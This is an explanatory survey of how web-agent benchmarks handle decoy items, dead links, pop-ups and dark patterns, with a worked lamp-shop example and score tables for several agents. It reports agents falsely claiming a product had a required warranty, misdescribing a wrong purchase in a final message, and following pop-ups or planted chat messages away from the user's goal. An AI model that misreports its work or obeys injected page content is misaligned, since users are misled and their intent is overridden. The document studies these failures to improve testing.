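# Distractors and Dead Ends in Tests of Web Agents

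## How a web agent is tested, and where a run can go astray

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites. It observes pages, clicks and types, and a large language model usually chooses each action. Researchers test web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Each task has a starting page, an instruction in ordinary language and a way to check whether the agent succeeded. The instruction may ask the agent to find a fact, such as the price of the cheapest direct flight, or to do something, such as make a booking.

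Two early benchmarks, WebArena (2023) and WebVoyager (2024), shaped the field. WebArena runs on self-hosted sites, which are copies that researchers run on their own machines, while WebVoyager sends agents to the live web. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 812 tasks in WebArena and 643 tasks on 15 sites in WebVoyager. In both types of test, agents waste some effort opening the wrong product, following links that lead nowhere and pressing buttons that do nothing. Sometimes this happens because the agent chose badly, and sometimes because the site's builders never made the page behind a link.

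### The loop, the budget and the checker

A run is a loop in which the agent observes the current page and chooses an action, and the browser performs the action and returns the next page. Each round is a step, and the recorded sequence of observations and actions is the trajectory.

Garg, Caples and colleagues define the loop formally in *REAL*, a 2025 benchmark with copies of 11 popular sites. At step $t$ the browser is in some state $s_t$, which includes everything the site has stored. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the site's code produces the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. The observation covers only part of the state, so an agent cannot know where a link leads until it follows it. This causes much of the trouble with decoys and dead links.

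A web agent may observe a page through a screenshot, the Document Object Model (DOM), or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's tree of every element on the page, and the accessibility tree is a related structure with the roles and labels that screen readers use. *WebFovea* (2026) distinguishes vision-based agents, which click at pixel coordinates, from DOM-based agents, which receive the page as a numbered list of elements. Set-of-Mark combines the two approaches by drawing the element labels onto the screenshot.

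Each way of showing a page to an agent leaves something out. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that page code exposes meanings that pixels obscure, while screenshots keep visual relationships that accessibility trees lack. A pop-up that covers a button is obvious in a screenshot, but a list of elements may still include the button without indicating that it is covered. Excel for the web draws much of its interface as an image, so an agent cannot read the spreadsheet grid from the page code, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026).

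*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the successor to WebArena, starts a fresh copy of the website for each task, logs in and opens the starting page. The agent then gets the instruction and a list of the sites it may use. It can click an element, fill in a field, choose from a menu, scroll, go to an address or go back. The run ends when the agent declares it has finished, or after 50 browser actions.

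That upper limit is the step budget, and it varies between tests. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of 165 WebArena tasks, allowed 15 actions in some conditions and 25 in others. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) allows 50. Artificial Analysis allows 120 turns for most of its tasks, but one turn can include several browser actions, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

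The checker, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run passed. For tasks that change something, Garg and colleagues compare the site's stored data before and after the run with a list of expected changes. For tasks that ask a question, they use a language model to grade the answer against a rubric. Kerboua and colleagues use up to three graders on each criterion. One program queries the site's database or looks for required words in the answer, another looks for patterns in the addresses and actions, and a language model reads the trajectory. Where the expected result is unambiguous, the database or text check alone decides. Otherwise, they apply the graders in turn until one accepts the run, so a correct but unexpected solution can still pass.

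Checkers differ in how much they consider the steps an agent took. Kerboua and colleagues include some required actions in their criteria, while Yuan and colleagues compare only the final output with the right answer. Under the second rule, an agent that wanders for forty steps before reaching the right answer scores the same as one that goes straight to it. Checkers also make mistakes. If an agent correctly replies "two years" but the checker accepts only "24 months", the test marks a completed task as failed, which is a checker false negative.

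### A small shop as a graph

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a website as a set of pages $P$, a navigation graph $L \subseteq P \times P$, a database and a set of tasks. A pair $(p, q)$ belongs to $L$ if page $p$ links to page $q$.

Imagine an online lamp shop with seven pages: Home, a list of desk lamps, a page for each of Lamps A, B and C, a basket, and Help. The task is to put the green desk lamp with a two-year guarantee in the basket. All three lamps are green, and on the list they have the same name and price. Each lamp's guarantee appears only on its own page, and only Lamp C's lasts two years. The reference path, a known sequence of actions that completes the task, has three clicks: the list, Lamp C, "Add to basket".

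Several things can draw the agent off that path.

| Term | Meaning | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Any content that does not serve the task but may draw an action | A winter sale banner |
| Decoy item | A distractor that resembles the item the task asks for | Lamps A and B |
| Interruption | A distractor that covers or competes with the page | A cookie notice that blocks clicks until the agent closes it |
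| Dead link | A link with no working page behind it | "Compare guarantees", which produces an error |
| Placeholder page | A stand-in for a page the designers did not build | Help, which reads "This content is unavailable" |
| Redirect | An automatic transfer from the requested address to another page | "Lamp repairs", which leads straight back to Home |
| Dead end | A page or state from which the agent can make no progress except by going back or starting again | The error page behind "Compare guarantees" |

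Some of the differences are clearer in the graph. "Compare guarantees" appears on the screen, but it cannot be in $L$ because its target is not in $P$. Help is in $P$, has an address and loads normally, so a program that checks only for error codes will miss it. The repairs link returns the agent to the page it came from, which can look the same as a click that did nothing. Many redirects are harmless, though. For example, many sites forward a visitor from the login page to the account page.

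A placeholder is also a dead end if it has no links onward. If the Help page has the shop's usual menu at the top, the agent can continue from there and loses about a step. Without the menu, it has to go back.

A graph of pages also leaves out things that change while the address stays the same. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) track the agent's position in more detail, including search settings, filters and open windows, and separately record which facts about each item the site has revealed so far. With this detail, a dead end can be a state of a page as well as a page itself. For example, if the agent sets a colour filter on the lamp list to red and the list becomes empty, the agent is still on the right page but cannot get any further until it undoes the filter.

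### Live sites, copies and generated sites

The hazards an agent meets depend heavily on where the test takes place.

Live websites contain advertisements, cookie notices and many near-identical products that no tester planted or counted. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports that commercial AI browsers had a clear advantage over agents in a standard research setup on complex pages and pages with pop-up advertisements. Anti-bot and verification systems frequently stopped the agents in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' ClawBench test, which covers 144 live platforms. Live pages also change or start blocking visitors, so a task that worked last year may no longer have an answer.

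Self-hosted copies remove most of that. Garg and colleagues fix every price, date and message on their sites and leave out CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. But copies are less realistic. Yuan and colleagues call such environments "clean" because they lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, and argue that they overstate how robust agents are. Designers also reproduce the main workflows of a familiar service but seldom every feature, so links to the missing parts are likely to be dead or lead to placeholders. Changes made during one task can also carry over to the next. Kerboua and colleagues reset each site before every task, and they note that WebArena and some of its successors let changes persist between runs.

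A copy does allow precise control over decoys. Chung and colleagues plant "hard negatives", items that have the same title, price and category as the target on the list. They differ only in a detail such as the seller or the delivery policy, which the agent can see only after opening the item. Lamps A and B are hard negatives. The designers decide how many to plant, and they plant none in tasks that name the target directly.

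In the newest setting, AI systems write the site itself. Yuan and colleagues use one AI agent to plan a task, another to build the pages, a third to repair them and add pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and simulated delays, and a fourth to replay the solution in a real browser. Dead ends, unlike these deliberate interruptions, are usually unintended. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that unchecked generated sites tend to contain broken links, unreachable pages and placeholder content. This setting overlaps with self-hosted copies, since a coding agent helped to build the ten sites that Chung and colleagues use, with people reviewing its work.

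### How well agents do in late 2026

The best agents now make almost no errors on some browser work. In results from December 8, 2026, Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. Terra and Opus lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most losses came from misreading the screen. But the tasks mainly involve editing files the agent is given, so they are weak evidence about how it would search an unfamiliar online shop.

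Claude Opus 5.5 also ties with GPT 6.1 Sol for first place on WebArena-Pro, with a score of 62.3% (November 2026). Much of the gap between this score and the one on the office tasks comes from how the tests are designed and scored. Kerboua and colleagues discarded any task that an AI agent solved on the first attempt. A WebArena-Pro run also passes only if it meets every criterion, whereas the office tasks give partial credit.

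Scores on the two older benchmarks have risen a lot. Yuan and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-4 originally completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 71.6% on WebArena-Verified, a later version with the same number of tasks. For WebVoyager, *HyWe* (2026) lists 90.6% for GPT-5 and 85.1% for GPT-5.5. As of April 2026, live tasks that end in an order, an application or a reservation were much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the eight models in ClawBench, at 33.3%.

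### Necessary, mistaken and forced detours

A detour is any stretch of a run that leaves the reference path. Not every detour should count against the agent, because the agent has to search for an answer that whoever wrote the reference path already knew.

In the lamp shop, the list gives no reason to prefer Lamp C. An agent that opens the lamps in random order, and stops when it finds the two-year guarantee, is equally likely to open zero, one or two decoys first. Each decoy adds two actions, one to open the page and one to go back. The agent needs three, five or seven actions, and five on average, even though it makes no mistakes. These detours are necessary because the agent can get the information it needs only by opening the pages. Similarly, when Gan and colleagues review failed runs, they do not mark harmless exploration as an error. They look for the earliest action, omission or unsupported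 belief that materially lowers the chance of finishing within the remaining budget.

A detour is mistaken if the agent had the information to avoid it. For example, the agent might open a floor lamp, or read that Lamp A has a one-year guarantee and later open Lamp A again. Such mistakes are hard to find automatically. Chung and colleagues compare a failed run with a successful run on the same task and find the last state the two share. If the runs then take different actions and neither action is the final one, they label the split a "wrong branch". This locates the divergence well enough, but it does not prove that the failed run's action there was unreasonable. The agent may have opened Lamp A for a good reason and gone wrong afterwards.

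A defect in the site can also force a detour on the agent. Suppose the shop published its guarantees only on the comparison page. The agent would be right to click "Compare guarantees", but the click would still produce an error. Dong and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent searching for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. They class such runs as broken tasks, separate from agent failures. The broader term "environment failure" covers any failed run caused by the site, the network, the task or the test software.

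One run can easily contain all three, and a click can change category when the agent repeats it. The first click on a dead button is the site's fault if the button looked like the way forward. By the sixth, the agent is at fault because it has had five chances to notice that nothing happens.

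## Why agents open decoy items

The lamp shop has two decoys, and a careful agent opens one of them on average. The same reasoning works for any number. Suppose a list shows one target and $k$ decoys that look identical to it, and the agent opens items in random order until it finds the target. The target is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the agent is equally likely to open 0, 1, 2 or any number up to $k$ decoys beforehand. The average is

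$$\frac{0+1+2+\dots+k}{k+1}=\frac{k}{2}.$$

With three decoys, the agent is equally likely to open zero, one, two or three of them, for an average of 1.5. Each opened decoy adds two actions, so the total increase is three actions on average and six at most. A careful agent will open at least one decoy in three runs out of four.

An agent has no reason to open decoy items when the task names its target. If it is asked to buy "the Lamp C desk lamp", it can find that name on the list and go straight to it without opening Lamp A.

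The calculation also assumes that the agent can stop once it finds a match. Some tasks ask for the best match instead. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, the correct choice among six options is usually the cheapest one that meets the user's requirement. In 46% of the test situations, only the details pages show which options meet it. An agent that opens the options from cheapest to most expensive can still stop at the first one that qualifies, but one that opens them in random order has to keep going after finding a match until it has ruled out every cheaper option.

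### How WebStep plants its decoys

Chung and colleagues built the WebStep benchmark to measure this kind of search. Its ten self-hosted sites are modelled on familiar services for email, calendars, team chat, shopping, food delivery, holiday lets, housing, coding questions, code repositories and jobs. Each site has 180 tasks, for a total of 1,800.

Each site keeps a hidden record of what the agent does. Each click goes to a model of the site, which works out the new state, and the site redraws the page from that state. The record therefore captures every change that matters to the task. It also merges low-level actions into meaningful ones, so a scroll and two clicks might appear as "open product".

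For each task, a program creates the target, adds hard negatives as decoys and fills the rest of the site with items that are clearly different. Only the target meets every condition in the instruction.

WebStep reports three success rates. Terminal success, the usual pass-or-fail measure, requires the right final action on the right item. Exploration success requires only that the last item the agent opened before its first attempt to finish the task was the target. Execution success is the share of runs with successful exploration that also end in terminal success.

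Some agents, Fara in particular, often find the right item but do not take the final action, for example because they are trained not to enter payment details. Unusually, WebStep's terminal score counts these runs as passes if the agent reached the decision point with enough information to act.

### What the six agents achieved

Of the six agents, Claude CUA runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI CUA on GPT-5.4 ("CUA" stands for computer-using agent). Qwen3.5-122B is a large open model, and the other three are small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained for this kind of work. All six work from screenshots, and Claude CUA also receives a list of page elements. Each run is limited to 50 turns. The figures below pool the 2026 results from the ten sites.

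| Agent | Terminal success | Exploration success | Execution success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude CUA | 85.3% | 90.7% | 93.9% |
| OpenAI CUA | 82.7% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 48.9% | 74.3% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 46.9% | 75.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.0% | 79.1% |

(An earlier draft tested five agents and put the three small ones at 31% to 33%, so other accounts of WebStep may give slightly different numbers.)

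For all six agents, more runs fail at finding the target item than at acting on it. The gap is widest for the small agents. GUI-Owl fails to find the target in 57% of its runs, but it completes the task in about four-fifths of the rest. The three small agents have almost the same terminal scores, but UI-TARS is the best of them at finding targets and the worst at acting on them.

Every agent does worse on tasks that depend on details pages than on tasks it can solve by filtering or sorting a list. Claude's exploration success drops from 98.2% on the filtering tasks to 88.3% on the details tasks, Qwen3.5's from 90.1% to 59.4%, and GUI-Owl's from 65.0% to 35.2%.

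### From one decoy to three

Exploration success falls for every agent as the number of decoys rises. For comparison, the last row of this table shows the chance that an agent would pick the target by opening one item at random and committing to it.

| Agent | 1 decoy | 2 decoys | 3 decoys | Relative loss from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude CUA | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 9% |
| OpenAI CUA | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% | 11% |
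| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% | 34% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% | 31% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% | 49% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 26% |
| One random pick | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 50% |

The two strongest agents keep about 90% of their success, while the others lose between 26% and 49% of theirs. A perfectly careful agent would lose none, because two more decoys would add only two actions on average.

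Fara's results look very much like guessing. Its success rate is about 1.3 times that of the random pick in all three columns, as one would expect from an agent that usually opens one plausible item and settles for it. GUI-Owl does worse than the random pick with one decoy, so it must often fail before decoys matter, for instance by never reaching the right list. Its loss is the smallest of the four weaker agents, but for this reason that doesn't show that it resists decoys better.

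The columns contain different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding a decoy to the same task. For example, Claude scores 90.6% on tasks that name their target, and so have no decoys. This is lower than its score on tasks with one decoy, because the tasks without decoys are difficult in other ways.

### Where failing runs part from successful ones

WebStep labels the point where a failing run parts from a successful one. Besides the wrong branch, where neither run takes the final action, it has two labels for when an agent commits:

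- **Late commitment.** The successful run takes the final action, while the failing run carries on.
- **Premature commitment.** The failing run takes the final action, while the successful run carries on gathering information.

When OpenAI CUA commits late, it tends to keep collecting evidence and rewording its searches, whereas GUI-Owl and Fara tend to keep moving between pages. When agents commit too early, they most often skip opening items and visiting other pages. The two strongest agents skip a search they needed in only 1% to 3% of their premature commitments. The small agents do so in 10% to 16% of theirs, so they sometimes act as if the answer were already on the screen.

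For every agent, failing runs most often first diverge from successful ones at an "inspect" action, the category that covers opening an item's page. GUI-Owl's failing runs also diverge unusually often at filters (31%), and those of Fara and UI-TARS at searches (30%).

With three decoys and one correct item, three in four careful runs open a wrong item first. The point where a failed run diverges from a successful one can therefore be a reasonable click, with the real error coming later, so opening the wrong item may not be the cause of most failures.

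In one of the paper's case studies, UI-TARS had to search for women's dresses, find the one with a two-year warranty and add it to the basket. It opened a cocktail dress from the search results, which was a reasonable choice because the results did not show warranties. It then added the dress to the basket without scrolling down to the warranty, and falsely stated in its written reasoning that the dress came with a two-year warranty. Opening the decoy took only one action, and the agent failed the task because it made up the warranty.

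*AgenticShop* (2026), a test of product search on the open web, found this failure at an even earlier stage. Its agents often stopped before reaching any product page, although they had instructions to return links to final products.

### Why the first item on the list has an advantage

The $k/2$ calculation assumes a random order, but agents favour the top of the list. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, the agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the product descriptions gave them little basis for choosing. When the products were identical and cost the same, every model chose the first one almost every time.

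A preference for items at the top of a list doesn't hurt an agent that checks what it opens. If the site shuffles the list, the target is equally likely to be in any position, so the agent still opens $k/2$ decoys on average. But if the agent opens only the top item, its score depends on how often the designers put the target first.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the effect of order directly, though with a document search tool and not a browser. They wrote short documents about fictional people and events, and asked questions such as who directed a symposium in 2003. The first page of results always held the same three documents: one that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Only the order of the first two changed. The agent had three tool calls, so after one search it could open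 at most two documents.

Placing the wrong document first made the agents more likely to give the wrong answer. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models and ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. Newer and stronger models were also affected, with increases of 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full and didn't have to search or open anything, the effect was undetectable in nine of the ten.

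The models went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer only in trials where it didn't open the right document. It opened the right document in only 58 of 200 trials, and gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

That second figure probably overstates how badly an agent would do in a shop, where it can confirm how long a lamp's guarantee lasts by opening the lamp's page. In the symposium question, two documents contradict each other and the agent has no tool calls left to look for a third, so even after opening the correct document, it can't confirm that the document is correct.

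The number of items an agent opens is a poor guide to how well it uses them. In a related experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, and Xiao and Yu instructed some of the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. With this instruction, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened documents with contrary evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

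### How much decoys cost newer agents

Decoys alone seem to do fairly little damage to the stronger agents of 2026. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal copy of a site and once on a copy made harder. Their main agents used six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pass rates fell by 4.8 points on tasks where the only change was added decoys, and by 51.5 points on tasks where the only change was that some actions silently failed, so that the page reported success but saved nothing. The gap is very large, but the two groups contain different tasks, and Yin and colleagues do not treat the comparison as proof of cause.

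The six models lose between 14.3 and 34.5 points in the study's broader category for difficulties in identifying the right thing on a page. Many of the changes in this category combine decoys with other faults, including silent failures, so the loss can't all be due to decoys.

When decoys do work, the agent makes the familiar mistake of accepting the first plausible result. Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value item among five-star home and kitchen products costing $50 to $100. The designers had added near-identical products, also with five stars and at almost the same price. Opus correctly sorted the list by rating, but took the first result to checkout without comparing it with the others. Its final message described the wrong product as the highest-rated one. The run used only 14 of the 40 steps allowed, so Opus had room to open the other two.

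### When a decoy is also a right answer

A decoy tests an agent only if it is a wrong answer. In one of Yin and colleagues' tasks, the agent must find the cheapest item in the electronics section and add it to the basket. The target is a $7.99 charging cable. The designers added three similar cables from the same category, also priced at $7.99, but the checker accepts only the original.

Under the study's stated rule, some attribute always separates the target from its decoys. That may be true here, but the instruction specifies only the cheapest item, and all four cables share the lowest price. An agent that adds one of the other three has followed the instruction but still fails, which is a checker false negative.

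Results from human participants suggest that this may not be the only unclear case. People attempted each task twice in a row, and on the second attempt, difficulties in identifying the right thing lowered their scores by 15.6 points, more than any other kind of difficulty. But there were only 45 of these tasks, and people can also miss a fair decoy.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests whether agents remember what a user likes, has a better rule for decoys. Each must satisfy the request but clearly break one of the user's preferences. The instructions for generating decoys require each entry to state which preference it breaks and how. They forbid decoys that only partly break a preference, because the checker might accept them as correct. Within those limits, the decoy should be as tempting as possible, with a well-known brand, a high rating or a name like "Best-Seller". SovereignPA-Bench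 similarly uses a decoy that meets the user's requirement and has the highest rating, but costs 10% to 25% more than the correct choice.

Agents fall for decoys that are unambiguously wrong. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which compares different ways for agents to use online shops, found that models tend to accept products that meet all but one of the requirements. For example, an agent asked for a single stick of computer memory might return a kit of several sticks with the same total capacity. When agents failed, they had usually picked the wrong version of the product, and few of the failures involved the basket or the checkout.

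### Telling necessary clicks from mistaken ones

A count of decoy clicks includes both reasonable searching and careless mistakes. To separate them, a designer can track which items could still be the target. Let $C_t$ be the set of items that remain possible given what the agent has seen by step $t$. Opening an item in $C_t$ is reasonable as long as the set has more than one member, while opening any item outside $C_t$ is a mistake.

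In the lamp shop, the set starts as Lamps A, B and C, and shrinks to B and C once the agent has read Lamp A's guarantee. Opening Lamp B next is reasonable, even though Lamp B is a decoy. Reopening Lamp A or opening a floor lamp falls outside the set. WebStep's hidden record includes the facts each page has revealed to the agent, so a program could sort the agent's choices this way without a human reviewer.

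Whether an agent needs to open decoys also depends on the site's tools. In one WebStep email task, a colleague has sent several similar messages, and the agent must star the one whose text mentions a certain project code. The reference path is to search for the colleague's name, open and close two decoy messages, then open the right one and star it. This takes seven actions, four of them on decoys. UI-TARS instead searched for the project code and starred the right message from the results, without opening either decoy.

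Reference paths can also be too short. In a shopping task that asks for a fiction book made of leather, the reference path is to search once, open the right book and add it to the basket. Other books match the search, and only the product pages show the material, but whoever wrote the path already knew which book was right. An agent that opened one wrong book first would look inefficient on any score based on path length, even though it had done nothing wrong.

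### Does the exploration measure penalise double-checking?

An agent can open decoys before the target and still pass the exploration measure. In one run on the code site, an agent opened the wrong repository, went back, found the right one and starred it. The run passed exploration but later failed because the agent never submitted a form.

Opening a decoy after the target can make an agent fail, because the formula uses only the last item opened. Suppose an agent opens Lamp C, sees the two-year guarantee, checks Lamp A to be sure, and then buys Lamp C. Whether it passes depends on where the shop puts its "Add to basket" button. If the button is only on each lamp's own page, the agent has to reopen Lamp C, which makes the target the last item again. In another case study, UI-TARS likewise found a sleeping bag of the right weight, checked two lanterns, then returned to the sleeping bag and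 added it to the basket. If the list has its own basket buttons, the agent can buy Lamp C from there. Lamp A is then the last item opened, and the formula marks a correct and careful search as a failure.

The published results put an upper limit on how often this happens. Each site has 180 tasks, so its percentages can be converted into numbers of runs. The six agents completed 10,800 runs, and 6,000 of them ended in terminal success. All but 38 of those also passed exploration, so at most 0.6% of successful runs lost credit for a final check. Eighteen of the 38 come from the housing site, where agents can finish some tasks from a page of saved homes without reopening the one they want. That fits the explanation, but some of the 38 may have another cause, such as an agent that chose the wrong item first and then corrected itself.

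The actual scoring also seems less strict than the formula. In the email task, UI-TARS starred the right message without opening anything, so it had no last item, and that run would fail under a literal reading of the formula. But all of UI-TARS's successful runs on the email site also passed exploration.

So the flaw has almost no effect on WebStep's results. It could matter much more on a shop with basket buttons in its lists. The fix there would be to accept any run in which the agent opened the target at any point before choosing it.

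Neither version can detect luck. With one decoy, an agent that opens an item at random and buys it without reading the page will pass exploration half the time. WebStep has a separate measure for this, called information coverage, which is the share of the relevant facts that the agent had seen by the time it committed:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant facts seen before committing}}{\text{all relevant facts}}.$$

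An agent that made a lucky guess would pass exploration with low coverage. But low coverage isn't always a fault, because the list of relevant facts is deliberately broad and a well-chosen search can make some of them unnecessary.

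## Pop-ups, advertisements and misleading buttons

Interruptions such as pop-ups and cookie banners appear whatever the agent does, unlike decoy items, which have no effect until the agent opens them. An interruption can harm a run in three ways. The lamp shop's cookie notice blocks clicks on Lamp C, and closing it adds a step. If the notice also offers a free magazine trial, the agent may accept it and start pursuing a goal the user never set.

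These three effects (blocking the target, adding a step and replacing the goal) need different remedies, but a pass rate alone doesn't show which one caused a failure. An advertisement in the margin blocks nothing and doesn't need to be closed, so its main risk is replacing the goal.

### How an interruption reaches the agent

An agent working from screenshots can notice a pop-up that covers a button more easily than one reading a text tree of the page, but it has more trouble closing the pop-up because it has to find the cross and click in exactly the right place. In the tree, the cross has its own label, but the pop-up is only a few more lines of text, so the agent may not realise that anything needs closing.

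Test software can tell an agent when something is blocking the page. In the text version of their test, Yin and colleagues remove elements that something else covers and mark any dialog that blocks the page with the word "OVERLAY". Their instructions tell the agent to deal with such dialogs first. This helps the agent a lot, so a good score doesn't show that it would notice a blocked page without the labels.

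Some interruptions are much harder to handle from a screenshot. *PrimBench*, an online guide to what appears to be an earlier version of the same test, describes a cookie or newsletter pop-up whose close button is 12 pixels across. It also describes an overlay with 2% opacity that intercepts every click on part of the page. Pressing Escape closes either one.

The guide requires that an attentive agent be able to notice every change, but a change counts as noticeable if it appears in the page's code. An agent that works only from screenshots never receives the code, so its best clue to the overlay is that its clicks have no effect.

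### "Caution for the Environment" (2024)

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of distraction that used 1,198 screenshots. In each trial, a model received a goal and one screenshot, then chose the next action. The action was faithful if it served the user's goal, distracted if it followed the distraction, and invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen.

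The test had four scenarios:

- **Pop-up box (662 samples).** A box covers a shop's homepage and suggests something unrelated. The faithful action is to decline or close it.
- **Search (250).** One invented result appears among real ones.
- **Recommendation (176).** One invented product appears among real ones.
- **Chat (110).** Messages in a chat window tell the agent to do something other than what the user asked.

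GPT-4o did best overall, with 74.3% faithful actions, 9.1% distracted and 20.2% invalid. These averages give each scenario equal weight, so the small chat set, where GPT-4o was faithful only 24.6% of the time, lowers its faithful average. Weighting every sample equally would raise that average to about 83%.

Ma and colleagues also gave the models a written list of the available actions along with the screenshot. This table shows the results for pop-ups.

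| Model | Faithful / distracted / invalid, screenshot only | Faithful / distracted / invalid, with actions listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6% / 6.5% / 6.8% | 73.0% / 26.0% / 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% / 11.9% / 10.8% | 77.9% / 21.7% / 0.5% |
| CogAgent | 52.7% / 30.6% / 16.7% | 43.4% / 53.3% / 3.3% |
| SeeClick | 6.6% / 2.2% / 91.2% | 78.3% / 12.4% / 9.3% |
| GLM-4v | 4.5% / 59.1% / 36.4% | 11.3% / 57.5% / 31.3% |

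SeeClick's results show why the invalid category matters. From screenshots alone, the model followed the pop-up in only 2.2% of cases, the lowest rate in the table, but 91.2% of its actions were invalid. It rarely followed the pop-up because its actions were so inaccurate. When it had a list to choose from, it followed the pop-up nearly six times as often.

The list made GPT-4o worse. Its invalid actions almost disappeared, but its distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0%. This may be because a list presents the pop-up's "accept" button like any other option, without showing that it belongs to an advertisement.

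The wording of the buttons also matters. In a small test with eight goals, Ma and colleagues rewrote the "accept" button so that its label could plausibly refer to the user's goal. The text of the box still made clear what the button did, but GPT-4o's rate of distracted actions rose from 5.0% to 39.5%. When they rewrote only the "reject" button, using emotional language in the style of "Cruelly Leave", the rate rose to 33.3%.

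### The objection from MIRAGE-Bench

A test built on screenshots may not predict how an agent behaves when it reads the page as text. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) put advertisements, surveys and notifications into the accessibility tree, a text representation of the page. They stopped recorded runs just before a decision, added the pop-up's text and asked each model for its next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action was faithful.

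Eleven of the 13 models acted on the pop-ups in about 2% of cases or fewer, and GPT-4o never did. The highest rates were 15.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with earlier visual tests, in which agents were easily distracted, and suggest that choosing a better input format could remove some of the risk.

But the two studies differ in more than format. Two models appear in both, and their rates differ less between the studies than the overall results do. GPT-4o's rate was 6.5% on screenshots and 0% in text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 11.9% and 8.2%. The most distractible model in the 2024 pop-up test, GLM-4v, was not in the later one. The pop-ups and the scoring also differ, and o4-mini agreed with human reviewers on only about 76% of a sample of 160 judgements from across the benchmark.

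The 2024 results also suggest that using text alone does not protect models from distraction, since a written list of actions made several of them more distractible. Showing the same pop-ups to the same models in both formats would test the objection fairly.

Both studies also look at a single action, so they can detect a replaced goal but can't measure how many steps an agent spends dismissing a pop-up or whether it finishes the task afterwards.

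### Designs that manipulate the user

Some interfaces mislead on purpose. Dark patterns are designs that steer users towards an outcome the designer wants, such as a costlier order or a subscription. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns, 600 of them on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of live ones. The patterns fall into six categories:

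- **Sneaking** adds items or costs without asking, for example through a box that is already ticked.
- **Urgency** uses countdowns and warnings about low stock.
- **Misdirection** uses confusing wording or makes one button much more prominent than another.
- **Social proof** cites other customers, whether or not they exist.
- **Obstruction** makes an option hard to find or use.
- **Forced action** demands something unrelated, such as opening an account.

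Every generated task has a control page, which is the same page without the dark pattern. The saved live pages have no control versions because the researchers couldn't cleanly remove the pattern from a real site.

The test also requires every pattern to be avoidable, even a "forced" action. The agent must be able to complete the task despite the pattern, and to avoid the pattern whether or not it completes the task. Without this rule, the only route to the checkout could run through an unwanted subscription, and the site would be at fault rather than the agent.

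The test has two measures. The success rate is the share of runs that reach the state the user asked for, even if the result includes something extra. Dark pattern effectiveness is the share of runs that trigger the pattern, whether or not they complete the task. A run in which the agent buys the right bouquet and an unrequested vase counts towards both. People had a success rate of 81.0% on the generated tasks and triggered the pattern in 31.0% of runs. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% of their runs did both.

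The agents had at most 15 steps. These are the results from December 2025:

| Agent | Success, control pages | Success, generated pages with pattern | Pattern triggered, generated | Pattern triggered, live copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 19.6% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 23.7% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 24.0% | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 26.2% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
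| Claude Sonnet 4 with Magnitude | 98.7% | 20.8% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3 with Browser-Use | 100% | 36.5% | 59.6% | 55.0% |
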